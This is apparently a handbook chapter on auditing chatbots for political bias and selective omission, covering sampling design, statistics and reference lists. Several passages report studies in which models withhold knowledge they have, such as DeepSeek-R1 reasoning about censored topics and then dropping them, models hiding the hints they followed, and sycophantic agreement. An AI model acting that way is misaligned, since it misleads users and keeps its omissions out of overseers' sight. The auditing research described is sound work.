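Comparative sampling means collecting answers under two or more conditions and comparing their distributions. For the congestion charge, the conditions could be the two cities where rival parties introduced it.

1. Choose the questions. The auditor draws up a varied set on the topic, such as whether the charge worked, who paid for it and whether other cities should copy it. Each has a version for each condition, and the versions differ in nothing else.
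2. Vary the wording. An omission that occurs only after the phrase "has it worked" may be a reaction to that phrase. Each question therefore needs several wordings, and both conditions should use the same ones.
3. Repeat each wording under every condition, in a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
4. Interleave the collection. If the auditor asked about the first city on Monday and the second on Friday, an update to the chatbot on Wednesday would look like favouritism. Sending the requests in random order spreads such changes over both conditions.
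5. Compare the two sets of answers, either by how often they mention particular points or by how far apart the texts are overall.

The first two steps are the easiest to do badly. Researchers who invent their own questions tend to write tidy, grammatical, exam-style ones, and a chatbot may behave differently when given the questions people really type.

### Building realistic prompts in bulk

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, took their prompts from real users instead, starting with 1.77 million opening messages from five public collections of chatbot conversations. Filtering by language and removing irrelevant subjects such as programming left about 408,000. After checking GPT-4's choices against 1,000 messages labelled by people, they used it to pick out 32,100 messages that concerned political issues. They grouped similar messages by computer, discarded groups of spam,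 extremely toxic requests and similar material, and took one issue from each of the 212 remaining groups.

The wordings came from the same messages, 8,700 of which GPT-4 identified as requests for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank and removed anything that took a side, but kept the spelling mistakes, which left templates like "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Combining 3,916 different templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, gives 2,490,576 prompts.

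In November 2024 the researchers tested eight models: GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen 2.5 and two of OLMo 2. They used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, so each model wrote 5,000 texts about the neutral version of each issue. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against, with a separate label for refusals, which gave a distribution of labels for each issue. On 180 of the 212 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts received the same label, and on 111 of those issues that label was for or against rather than neutral.

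Because the templates are the same for every issue and model, a difference between two issues can't arise because users requested more poems about one of them. But when the students removed everything that took a side, they also removed the leading phrases that real users often include, which may trigger one-sided answers. The design also gives every combination of template and issue equal weight, although some combinations must be very rare in practice. And a request for an essay or a song isn't a request for information. Röttger and colleagues point out that others could use the same process to build a set of information-seeking prompts, which would suit an audit of omissions better.

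### Excess difference

The search auditors measured their noise floor with a single duplicate account, but one duplicate is not enough for text, because the amount of difference varies from one pair of answers to the next. The auditor can instead average the differences over many pairs.

Let *d* be any measure of the distance between two texts. Let *D*(A, B) be the mean distance between answers from condition A and answers from condition B, and let *D*(A, A) and *D*(B, B) be the mean distances between different answers within each condition. The excess difference is

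*E* = *D*(A, B) − [*D*(A, A) + *D*(B, B)] / 2

The second term is the noise floor. With ten answers per condition, the first term averages 100 pairs, and each of the two means in the noise floor averages 45. Suppose answers about different cities are 0.50 apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while answers about the first city are 0.43 apart from each other and answers about the second are 0.41 apart. The noise floor is the average of the last two figures, 0.42, so the excess difference is 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08. Someone who compared only one answer about each city would have seen a distance of around 0.50 and might have attributed all of it to the party.

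The distances within each of the two conditions are also worth reporting separately. If answers about one city vary far more than answers about the other, some residents get a less dependable account, even if the average content is the same.

Chance alone will usually make *E* a little more or less than zero, so the auditor needs to know how large it could get if the condition made no difference. In that case, the labels "first city" and "second city" would be arbitrary. A permutation test randomly shuffles them among the answers and recalculates *E*, perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the shuffles give an *E* at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is (12 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 1.3%. The shuffling has to move whole answers, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, because distances that share an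 answer aren't independent. If the audit covers several questions, the labels should be shuffled separately within each wording.

Rauba and colleagues tested a related method by asking a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. Their score compares the spread of similarities within the original answers with the spread of similarities between the two sets. For GPT-4, the instruction to act as a doctor scored 0.22 and the one to act as a comedian scored 0.32. Only the comedian's score was larger than shuffling would readily produce, so a score of 0.22 in this experiment was consistent with no change.

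An auditor can also check the whole procedure by comparing two independent samples from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* before looking for differences between models. If the test shows a difference, there is a fault in the collection or the analysis, perhaps because the sampling wasn't properly interleaved.

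### What a text distance misses

The excess difference depends on the choice of *d*. The distance can be 1 minus the Jaccard index, calculated on the words of two answers instead of web addresses. This is easy to calculate and check, but two answers that make identical points in different words can be far apart. For example, "shops sold less" and "retail revenue fell" have no words in common.

A common alternative uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between two texts depends on the angle between their lists. Rauba and colleagues used embeddings because small changes in phrasing strongly affected measures of word overlap. But they found that the scores and *p*-values depended on the embedding model, and they warn that a null result means only that the chosen measure detected no change.

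Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a much cruder measure, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. If distance is defined as 1 minus this similarity, their test statistic is twice the excess difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected changes to a model, such as compression, with a median probability of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 produced different distributions of text from the versions Meta had released. Checking only whether whole texts were identical would have worked less well with so few answers, since there might have been no matches. But counting matching positions would be poorly suited to detecting bias, because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later word.

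All these measures are weak at detecting a single omission. If one answer has 150 different words and a second version adds a sentence about the ring road with ten new ones, the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 150/160, or about 0.06, which is small next to a noise floor of 0.42. A change in tone or layout could easily produce a larger distance without omitting anything. A text distance can show whether a condition changes answers at all, which is particularly useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. To show that answers omit the ring road more often for one city, the auditor has to count mentions of the ring road.

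### How many answers are enough?

Counting mentions turns the comparison into a familiar one between two percentages. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *m* is their average, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 sets the audit's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For rates of 80% and 60%, the formula gives 82 answers per condition. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number.

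| Mention rates | Gap | Independent answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 40 points | 23 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 82 |
| 80% and 70% | 10 points | 294 |
| 80% and 75% | 5 points | 1,094 |

An audit with ten answers per condition can therefore detect only enormous differences, and its failure to find one is not evidence of balance.

The word "independent" hides a further cost. Some questions almost always elicit the ring road and others almost never do, so ten answers to one question tell the auditor less about the topic than one answer to each of ten questions. The within-question correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers to one question are. With *k* repeats of each question, the number of answers needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

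design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

With ten repeats per question and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The auditor therefore needs 304 answers per condition instead of 82, which takes 31 questions asked ten times each. Asking 82 different questions once each would be as informative. More repeats soon add little, since ten answers to one question provide as much information as 2.7 independent answers, and a hundred provide only as much as 3.3.

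Treating related answers as independent makes an audit look more precise than it is. Miller recalculated the margin of error for a model's score on a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage, and found that it was three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent. Different wordings of one question cause the same problem. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question but counted them together as one independent unit.

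The design effect applies to claims about a whole topic, such as how the chatbot treats congestion charges. It does not apply when the auditor cares about particular questions for their own sake. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, only the randomness of the model's answers matters then, and more repeats will reduce it. An auditor who wants to know what a chatbot tells people who ask exactly "Where do I vote?" can ask that question 82 times.

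### Asking the same questions in both conditions

Much of the extra cost disappears if both conditions use the same questions. A question that seldom elicits the ring road for one city will probably seldom elicit it for the other. When the auditor subtracts one rate from the other question by question, that shared tendency cancels. If *r* is the correlation between the questions' mention rates in the two conditions, the design effect falls to approximately

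1 + (*k* − 1)ρ − *k*ρ*r*

With ten repeats and a ρ of 0.3, an *r* of 0.5 reduces the design effect from 3.7 to 2.2 and the number of answers needed per condition from 304 to 181. An *r* of 0.8 reduces the design effect to 1.3 and the number of answers to 107. At an *r* of 0.9, the design effect is 1.0 and the auditor again needs 82 answers.

The saving depends on the condition having a similar effect on every question. If the chatbot favours one party on who pays the charge but not on air quality, *r* will be lower. An auditor also should not use the formula to justify a very short list of questions. With ten repeats per question, eighty-two answers would come from about eight questions, which are a poor sample of any political topic however precisely the auditor measures the answers.

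### Testing many points at once

A real audit will look at more than the ring road. Suppose it compares 20 points between the two cities, and the chatbot treats the cities identically. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor who reports only the most striking difference will therefore report a false alarm in most audits of an even-handed chatbot.

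The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 points, each difference must meet a threshold of 0.25%, and telling 80% from 60% takes 156 independent answers per condition instead of 82. Holm's method is less strict. It applies the 0.25% threshold to the smallest *p*-value, divides 5% by 19 for the next smallest, and continues until a *p*-value misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences an audit reports. That may suit a broad first search, where a few false leads are tolerable, but it is a weaker basis for accusing a company of favouring a party.

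Any correction has to count all the comparisons the auditor made, including those that were not significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies Holm's or the Benjamini-Hochberg method to every pair of models, not just those a user might want to report. An auditor who tries three text distances and keeps the one with the smallest *p*-value should likewise correct for all three.

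Another safeguard is to look for differences in one set of answers and test them in a new one. Kaplan first ran questions on seven kinds of behaviour, chose the two with the clearest shifts and wrote new questions for both. All reported results for those two came from the new questions. Likewise, an auditor who noticed in a trial run that the ring road was missing for one city could test only that hypothesis in the main audit. The audit would then need 82 independent answers per condition rather than 156.

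## How can an auditor detect what an answer leaves out?

Auditors check an answer against a reference list, which is the set of points they expect a complete answer to contain. They need the list because they can't identify what is missing by reading the answer alone. For example, an auditor can count mentions of the ring road only after deciding that the ring road belongs in the answer.

An auditor without a list could ask a careful reader or another language model whether anything is missing, but a model may not notice omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with the notes that AI tools write from medical consultations. They made flawed copies of accurate notes, some lacking a fact from the consultation and others with a fact added or altered. They then gave the notes and the transcript to an LLM judge, a language model that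 scores other models' output, which they set up in eight different ways. The judges scored the flawed note below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been left out. Guessing would have achieved 50%.

The judge detected more omissions when it had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI systems, so they have some interest in showing that the usual checks fail. Unlike their judges, someone auditing answers about a congestion charge has no transcript and must get the list of facts from somewhere else.

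### Calculating an omission rate

The basic measure is the share of non-refusing answers that lack a listed point, averaged over points and then over questions. Suppose the list for a question has *m* points and the auditor has *n* answers that aren't refusals. If *u*₁ is the number of those answers that lack the first point, *u*₂ the number that lack the second, and so on, the omission rate for the question is

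O = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₘ) / (*m* × *n*)

The audit's omission rate is the mean of O across the questions, so a question with three listed points counts as much as one with thirty.

Say the auditor asks 100 times whether the congestion charge has worked, and the chatbot refuses to answer ten times. The list contains the six findings of the city's review.

| Listed point | Answers lacking it (of 90) | Share |
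|---|---|---|
| Traffic in the centre fell | 9 | 10% |
| Air pollution in the centre fell | 18 | 20% |
| The revenue went to buses | 18 | 20% |
| Traffic on the ring road rose | 72 | 80% |
| Shops in the centre sold less | 63 | 70% |
| Low-paid drivers lose a larger share of income | 54 | 60% |

The omission rate is 234 / 540, or 43%. This figure measures how incomplete the answers are, but it doesn't show whether they favour one side, because a chatbot that dropped each point 43% of the time would get the same score. The auditor has to calculate the rate separately for each side to find that out. Here the rate is 17% for points in favour of the charge and 70% for points against it, and this gap of 53 percentage points is the evidence of selective omission.

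Counting the ten refusals as answers that omit everything would raise the overall omission rate to 49%, but it would combine refusals, which users can see, with omissions, which they can't. Excluding refusals, however, makes a chatbot look more complete than it is if it refuses the questions it would have answered worst, so an omission rate means little without the refusal rate.

The list also needs to separate important facts from minor ones, or the auditor will penalise every short answer for leaving out trivia. In a 2003 competition for question-answering systems, assessors listed the facts relevant to a question and marked each as either vital, meaning that a good answer had to contain it, or merely good to have. They then checked whether each answer expressed each fact, in any wording. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) automated both steps with language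 models and added a label for partial mentions. The automatic scores agreed well with human scores about which systems were better overall, but less well on individual questions.

Deciding which points are vital takes judgement. Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same medical details, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66. An auditor should therefore write down the criteria for a vital point before marking any, and publish them with the results.

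### Official records

For some questions, a public body keeps a complete record that nobody seriously disputes, and the auditor can check answers against it. States United did this for voting information, using state election websites. In its first round, in September and October 2025, it put three basic questions to ChatGPT and Google AI (the summary above Google's search results) for six states. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In the second round, in January and February 2026, it asked a wider set of questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and its coders found no factual errors in 402 answers. The questions and states changed between rounds, so the drop doesn't measure improvement precisely.

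In the same error-free round, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and Google's summaries did so in 44.4%. The samples are small. The state-by-state results imply 16 of 18 answers for ChatGPT and 4 of 9 for Google, across only three questions. Much of the problem came from Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and was still open for filing. Every answer about its race was incomplete, compared with 44.4% of answers about Pennsylvania's.

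States United counted an answer as incomplete if it left out any known declared candidate, so one that named eight of Arizona's nine counted the same as one that named two. This measure rises with the number of candidates. If a chatbot mentioned each candidate with an independent probability of 95%, it would give an incomplete list 10% of the time in a two-person race and 37% of the time in a nine-person race, while the omission rate defined above would be 5% in both. The 88.9% figure therefore shows that voters rarely got the full list, but it doesn't measure what share of the candidates was missing.

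Even an official list can be out of date by the time an auditor uses it. Candidates were still entering the Arizona race during data collection, so it is fairest to compare each answer with the list as it stood on the day the answer was given. An official list also covers only some of what an answer should include. States United considered it most important that an answer mention the state's election website, which ChatGPT did in 39.4% of its answers and Google's summaries did in 55.6%. That standard is sensible for voting questions, but it is States United's judgment and could not have come from an official list.

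States United also tried to find out whether Google's election answers depend on the user. It collected some answers from a private browser window with no account, and others from a Google account with a history of visiting pages that question the integrity of recent US elections. Around 2 February 2026, partway through the collection, Google AI stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only links. Answers in the private window had averaged 224.5 words in late January, while the links-only answers had nine words of text.

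All 79 answers from the sceptic account date from 2 February or later and contain only links. The January summaries differ from them in both account and format, so comparing the two sets can't show which made the difference. The links-only answers from the private window are a fairer comparison. They averaged 1.6 links to state government sites, against 1.9 for the sceptic account, and 0.7 links to sites of mixed or poor reliability, against 0.8. This is mild evidence that the account made little difference to the links, but it doesn't show what Google would have written or left out in a summary for a sceptic.

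If the researchers had alternated between the two conditions from the start, they would have collected summaries from both before the switch. Summaries reappeared in the private window on a few days in mid-February, but the researchers collected nothing from the sceptic account on those days. They did not code links-only answers for completeness because there was no text to judge. An audit that coded them would have to decide whether to count nine words and some links as a refusal or as an answer that omits everything.

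### Experts and opposing sources

No standard list exists of what a fair answer about congestion charges should mention, so the usual approach is to have experts write one, as physicians have done for health questions. The experts need to write it for this purpose, because documents they wrote for other reasons can also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes by clinicians, drawn from two public collections, with the consultations they summarised, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. An auditor who used such notes as reference lists would not notice when an answer left out the same facts as the clinicians.

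An auditor can instead correct a list drafted by a model, which is cheaper but carries a similar risk. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reviewed drafted answer keys for 240 vocabulary items. It caught 71% of the wrong entries that the researchers had planted but only 10% of the correct entries they had deleted. The ratio changed with a stronger reviewer and more information, but deletions remained harder to catch. Nobody has shown that human experts are equally weak at spotting deletions, but it seems prudent for them to write their own list before they look at a model's draft.

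On political questions the experts may belong to one of the camps, so an auditor can instead build the list from sources on several sides. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* for 1,907 questions about the news. Each question came with three articles on the same issue, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and the researchers kept only questions that each article could answer on its own. GPT-4o-mini answered every question three times, using a different article each time. The researchers broke these answers into about 71,400 single facts and labelled each as shared between outlets or specific to one. They also labelled which of the facts specific to one outlet could sway a reader's view of the event.

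Lai and colleagues then gave all three articles to the systems under test and checked which facts survived in the combined answer. Every system had the same articles, so a lack of information couldn't explain a missing fact. All the systems were more likely to repeat swaying facts from some outlets than from others, but which side they favoured differed between generations of models. The result depends on shaky labels, since human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were swaying. The list of facts also includes only those GPT-4o-mini found in each article. If it missed an awkward fact in the right-leaning article, the test couldn't penalise a system for omitting that fact.

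If an auditor adapts this for the congestion charge by collecting points from both campaigns, one campaign could split a single complaint about the ring road into noise, fumes, accidents, delays and danger to schoolchildren. Most short answers would omit most of these, so the chatbot would appear biased against that campaign. The auditor could make this harder by asking each campaign for its five most important points and merging equivalent points.

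### Agreement among models

Writing lists of expected content by hand becomes impractical for thousands of questions. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) instead used the models' own answers to determine what to expect. They reasoned that if nearly all the models mention something, a model that doesn't has left it out.

Their data were answers to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The 14 models, all 2024 versions, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini, Grok 1.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral Large, Jamba 1.5, DeepSeek V2.5, Qwen 2.5, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT. Each received the request in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. This produced 156,486 answers, which works out at one per person for each combination of model and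 language. About 3.3% were refusals, and the researchers set aside another 8.8% because the description didn't match the person.

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then checked each description against three lists: the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and 14 international crimes such as genocide and corruption. For every item, it recorded whether the description presented the person as helping, harming, both or neither. An accusation or piece of praise counted as expected if it appeared in the descriptions from at least 80% of the models that gave a valid one.

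The table gives results for accusations of crimes in the English answers. Each cell is the share of people for whom a model missed at least one expected accusation, and the column headings show how many people had at least one such accusation.

| Model | Born in China (9) | Russia (47) | United States (42) | Other developed countries (310) | Africa (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxiaoyan | 33.3% | 17.0% | 16.7% | 13.2% | 28.1% |
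| Claude | 11.1% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 23.4% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek | 11.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| YandexGPT | 11.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

Wenxiaoyan has the highest rate in four of these five columns, and its own highest rate, 33.3%, is for people born in China. That is only three of nine people, and each model described each of them only once in English, so it is weak evidence that Wenxiaoyan protects Chinese politicians. The 28.1% for African-born figures represents 18 people and is more reliable, but it has no obvious political explanation. Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship mostly follows the company's home audience, which fits their data on refusals better than their data on omissions. YandexGPT refused 30.5% of requests about Russian-born figures across all its languages, more than for any other region, yet it missed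 an expected accusation for only one of the 47 in English. Its low omission rate may partly reflect which people it described.

When all 14 models describe someone, the 80% rule lets the audit detect an omission only if no more than two models share it. A point needs 12 mentions to count as expected, because 11 would be 78.6%. If DeepSeek, Qwen and Wenxiaoyan all left out an accusation against a Chinese official, it would have at most 11 mentions, and the audit would record no omission. The threshold therefore hides coordinated silence among the three Chinese models, which many readers would want such an audit to find.

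Noels and colleagues worry that the consensus might reflect Western views and make other models look as if they omit too much, because nine of the 14 models come from the United States, France or Israel. The threshold reduces this risk somewhat, since any 12 models must include at least three of the five Chinese and Russian ones. But it can't detect points that every model leaves out. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, so if traffic on ring roads seldom appears in those collections, it will be missing from the consensus list too.

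Consensus was also rarer for some groups than for others. Only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures (16%) had an expected accusation, compared with 102 of 408 people born elsewhere in Asia (25%). The models may have disagreed about the Chinese figures, or several of them may have omitted the same things. Recalculating with a threshold of 50%, or with the models from each country as a separate panel, would help to distinguish these explanations.

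The audit did not control for answer length. The three models that Noels and colleagues single out for high omission rates, Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT, also wrote the shortest answers, averaging between 1,011 and 1,155 tokens, compared with 2,884 for DeepSeek. Answer length could therefore explain much of the difference in omission rates between models.

### The model's own reasoning

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a few companies let developers read it. An auditor can use this reasoning as a reference list to check the answer against, without relying on outside judgement about what belongs on the list. If a point appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model had it available and left it out.

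Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this approach on DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored, and in February and March 2025 asked the model to comment on each, in Chinese and through the developer API. Four requests returned an error message about risky content and eight returned a blank reply. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none. This happened most often with topics about legal institutions, politics and historical events. It never happened with the 37 topics on technology, the environment and rural issues, or with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

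The 72 cases are good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 steered away from certain subjects, but weaker evidence of selective omission. An answer with no words from the topic has usually changed the subject, which is closer to an undeclared refusal than to a one-sided account. The comparison topics add less than they seem to, because if their true rate had also been 11%, there would still be a 10% chance of seeing no cases among 20. The word count can also mislead, because an answer may discuss a topic in other words, and the reasoning tends to contain the topic's words because it begins by restating the request.

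To look for subtler omissions, Qiu and colleagues pasted R1's reasoning into a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" often appeared in this expected answer but not in R1's actual answer, which the researchers interpret as suppression. However, the words most often missing also included "review", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". These are roughly the words one would expect if V3 treated the reasoning as a draft and gave feedback on it. It is hard to know how much of the difference is suppression without running the same test on many harmless topics about China.

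A model's reasoning is longer than its answer and nearly always contains material that the answer drops. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave twelve models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, with misleading hints attached, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint, its reasoning contained words connected with the hint and its answer contained none. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and was 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Because models evidently leave things out even without political pressure, a gap between reasoning and answer is informative only when it is larger for sensitive topics than for comparable ordinary ones.

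If the reasoning mentions a specific fact that the answer omits, such as the 8% rise in traffic on the ring road, the model had that fact available while writing, so ignorance can't explain the omission. The comparison doesn't show why the model left the fact out. A fact's absence from the reasoning also doesn't show that the model lacked it. In 11.8% of Young's cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer contained any of the words, although the model had followed the hint.

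### Controlling for length

A 100-word answer will omit more of the points on an auditor's checklist than a 300-word answer, whatever the model's politics. An auditor who compares models that typically write answers of different lengths may therefore be measuring only the difference in length.

The most direct remedy is to ask every model for answers of the same length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, did this by instructing the model to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Suppose one chatbot normally writes 100 words about the congestion charge and omits 60% of the listed points, while another writes 300 words and omits 30%. If both omit about 45% when asked for 200 words, the original difference in omissions was due to length. The auditor should still record the actual word counts, since some models follow length instructions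 loosely.

However, asking for longer answers can make them less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of facts they could support in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. They attributed the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it had learned well. An audit that scores completeness but not accuracy would favour a chatbot that pads its answers with guesses.

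Specifying a length also changes the question, and few people who ask about a congestion charge do so. The auditor can instead collect ordinary answers, sort them into bands such as 100 to 150 words, and compare models within each band. This works only if the models' answers overlap in length. A third option is to divide the number of listed points an answer covers by its number of sentences, which *Insider Knowledge* (2026) calls nugget density. But density can be higher for answers that say less. An answer that covers two points in three sentences scores 0.67, while one that covers all six in twelve sentences scores 0.50, although the second would serve most residents better.

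The most important test for selective omission is whether the gap in coverage between the two sides remains when the answer's length changes. Two chatbots might each omit half the listed points in a 100-word answer.

| | Points for the charge omitted | Points against omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, 100 words | 50% | 50% |
| Chatbot A, 300 words | 15% | 15% |
| Chatbot B, 100 words | 20% | 80% |
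| Chatbot B, 300 words | 10% | 20% |

When its answers must be shorter, Chatbot A drops points from both sides evenly. Chatbot B's longer answers are nearly balanced, but under a tight length limit it drops the points against the charge first. A company that shortened Chatbot B's answers to save money could therefore make them much more one-sided without changing anything political.

Measuring coverage alongside bias can also show when answers become less biased mainly because they contain fewer facts. Lai and colleagues tested four methods for reducing bias and found that they worked largely by shortening the answers, which left out facts of every kind, including the swaying ones.

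One argument against adjusting for length at all is that a short answer can itself be the omission. If a chatbot writes 300 words about most city policies but 60 about one that embarrasses its owner, comparing the answers at equal length would hide that difference. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which Chinese models gave shorter answers than other models to politically sensitive questions. It is safest to report both the unadjusted result, which shows what users receive, and the equal-length result, which helps explain it.

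### Missing knowledge and unspoken knowledge

Even after the auditor accounts for length, a point may be missing either because the model lacked the information or because it had the information and didn't use it. Asking about the point directly can often show which. Suppose the ring road appears in only 20% of answers about whether the charge has worked. The auditor then asks in 100 new conversations, "What happened to traffic on the ring road after the charge began?" If 90 replies give the 8% rise, the chatbot had the information but seldom included it. If most replies are wrong or say that no figures exist, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation.

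The follow-up question must not reveal the answer. If a resident asks "Didn't the charge push traffic onto the ring road?", the chatbot may agree out of sycophancy, whether or not it knows about the effect. It's better to ask for a detail that the question doesn't contain, such as how much traffic rose. The auditor can also mix in questions about invented effects, such as how many schools closed because of the charge. If the chatbot gives a number for these too, its answers about the ring road deserve less trust.

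Web search complicates the test, because a question about the ring road prompts a new search. A correct reply then shows that the information was on the web, but not that the chatbot had it when it wrote the first answer. The auditor can turn search off, where the product allows it, or check whether the pages retrieved for the first answer already contained the figure.

Refusals can also help an auditor distinguish withheld knowledge from faulty knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used 29 sensitive survey questions to compare how often models refused a topic with how accurate they were when they answered. Models refused 42% of the time on LGBTQ+ questions but were reasonably accurate when they answered, which suggests that they often withheld knowledge they had. On gender equality they refused only 22% of the time and answered badly, which suggests faulty knowledge. Because there were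 so few questions per topic, the method is more convincing than the particular results.

Repeating the original question is another way to find knowledge that a model's answer leaves out. Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects that China censors, ten times each. To build a reference list, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer every question 20 times. The list contained more than 1,500 facts, each of which appeared in at least three of those answers and was verified by another model. The Qwen3 models usually gave false or evasive answers but occasionally gave correct ones. For example, when asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur culture, one model most often praised the government's support for the culture but sometimes described the restrictions on it. A model is unlikely to guess specific restrictions correctly, so even infrequent correct answers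 are evidence that it has the knowledge.

A model's failure to produce a fact is much harder to interpret. Across ten ordinary answers to each question, the smaller Qwen3 model mentioned 26% of the listed facts. After the researchers modified it in a way that added no information about the censored subjects, it mentioned 73%. An auditor who relied only on ordinary questions would have concluded that the model lacked information it already had.

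## How can ranking be measured in a written answer and its sources?

A chatbot answer that mentions all six findings on the reference list for the congestion charge can still favour one side through ranking. Search results are ranked in a single numbered list, but a written answer ranks through the order of its points, the space it gives each one, and the choice and order of the sources it cites. An auditor has to measure these three separately because they can emphasise different findings, as when an answer opens with the ring road but spends most of its length on cleaner air.

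### Order and space in the text

The simplest measure of order is the probability that one side's point comes first. An auditor can estimate it from repeated answers to the same question, but should count only answers that mention both sides. Otherwise an answer that mentions only one side would count as ranking that side first, and the audit would report the same fault twice, once as an omission and once as ranking bias.

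The auditor can measure the space given to each side by its share of words, which is the number of words about that side's points divided by the total for both sides. A human coder or an LLM judge first assigns each sentence to a side, or each clause if a sentence covers both, and excludes neutral material such as an explanation of how drivers pay.

First mention ignores everything after the first point, and the share of words ignores order. A position-weighted word share combines the two. Let *L*ⱼ be the number of words in sentence *j*, counting from the top, and let *d* be a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor picks. Each word in sentence *j* gets a weight of *d*ʲ⁻¹, so with a *d* of 0.8 a word counts for 80% as much as one in the sentence before. The weighted share for side A is

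W(A) = (sum of *d*ʲ⁻¹*L*ⱼ over the sentences for A) / (sum of *d*ʲ⁻¹*L*ⱼ over the sentences for either side)

Each of the four answers below mentions all six findings, in sentences of 20 words.

| Answer | First point | Words for the charge | Weighted share (*d* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences for, then three against | For | 50% | 66% |
| Alternating, starting with one for | For | 50% | 56% |
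| Three sentences against, then three for | Against | 50% | 34% |
| Three sentences for, then one that packs in all three points against | For | 75% | 83% |

The weighted share depends heavily on *d*. For the first answer, it is 54% when *d* is 0.95 and 89% when *d* is 0.5. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson could match their weights to data on how often people click each search result, but an auditor of chatbots rarely knows how far down an answer people read. It is safer to publish the result for several values of *d* and to treat a lean that changes direction between them as unproven.

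Any scoring method that gives later sentences less weight gives the least to the last sentence, where many answers put their verdict. A closing line such as "On balance, the charge has worked" may influence a resident more than anything before it. The auditor should record such verdicts separately.

### The order of names in the question

If a question names two options, a chatbot may discuss them in that order. Suppose an auditor asks which of two candidates, A and B, has the better housing plan. A comes first in 70% of answers to "A or B" and in 45% of answers to "B or A". The average, 57.5%, estimates the model's own tendency to put A first, because each candidate is named first in one of the two wordings. The difference, 25 points, is the prompt-order effect. An auditor who used only one wording would have reported either a strong preference for A or a mild preference for B, depending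 on the wording.

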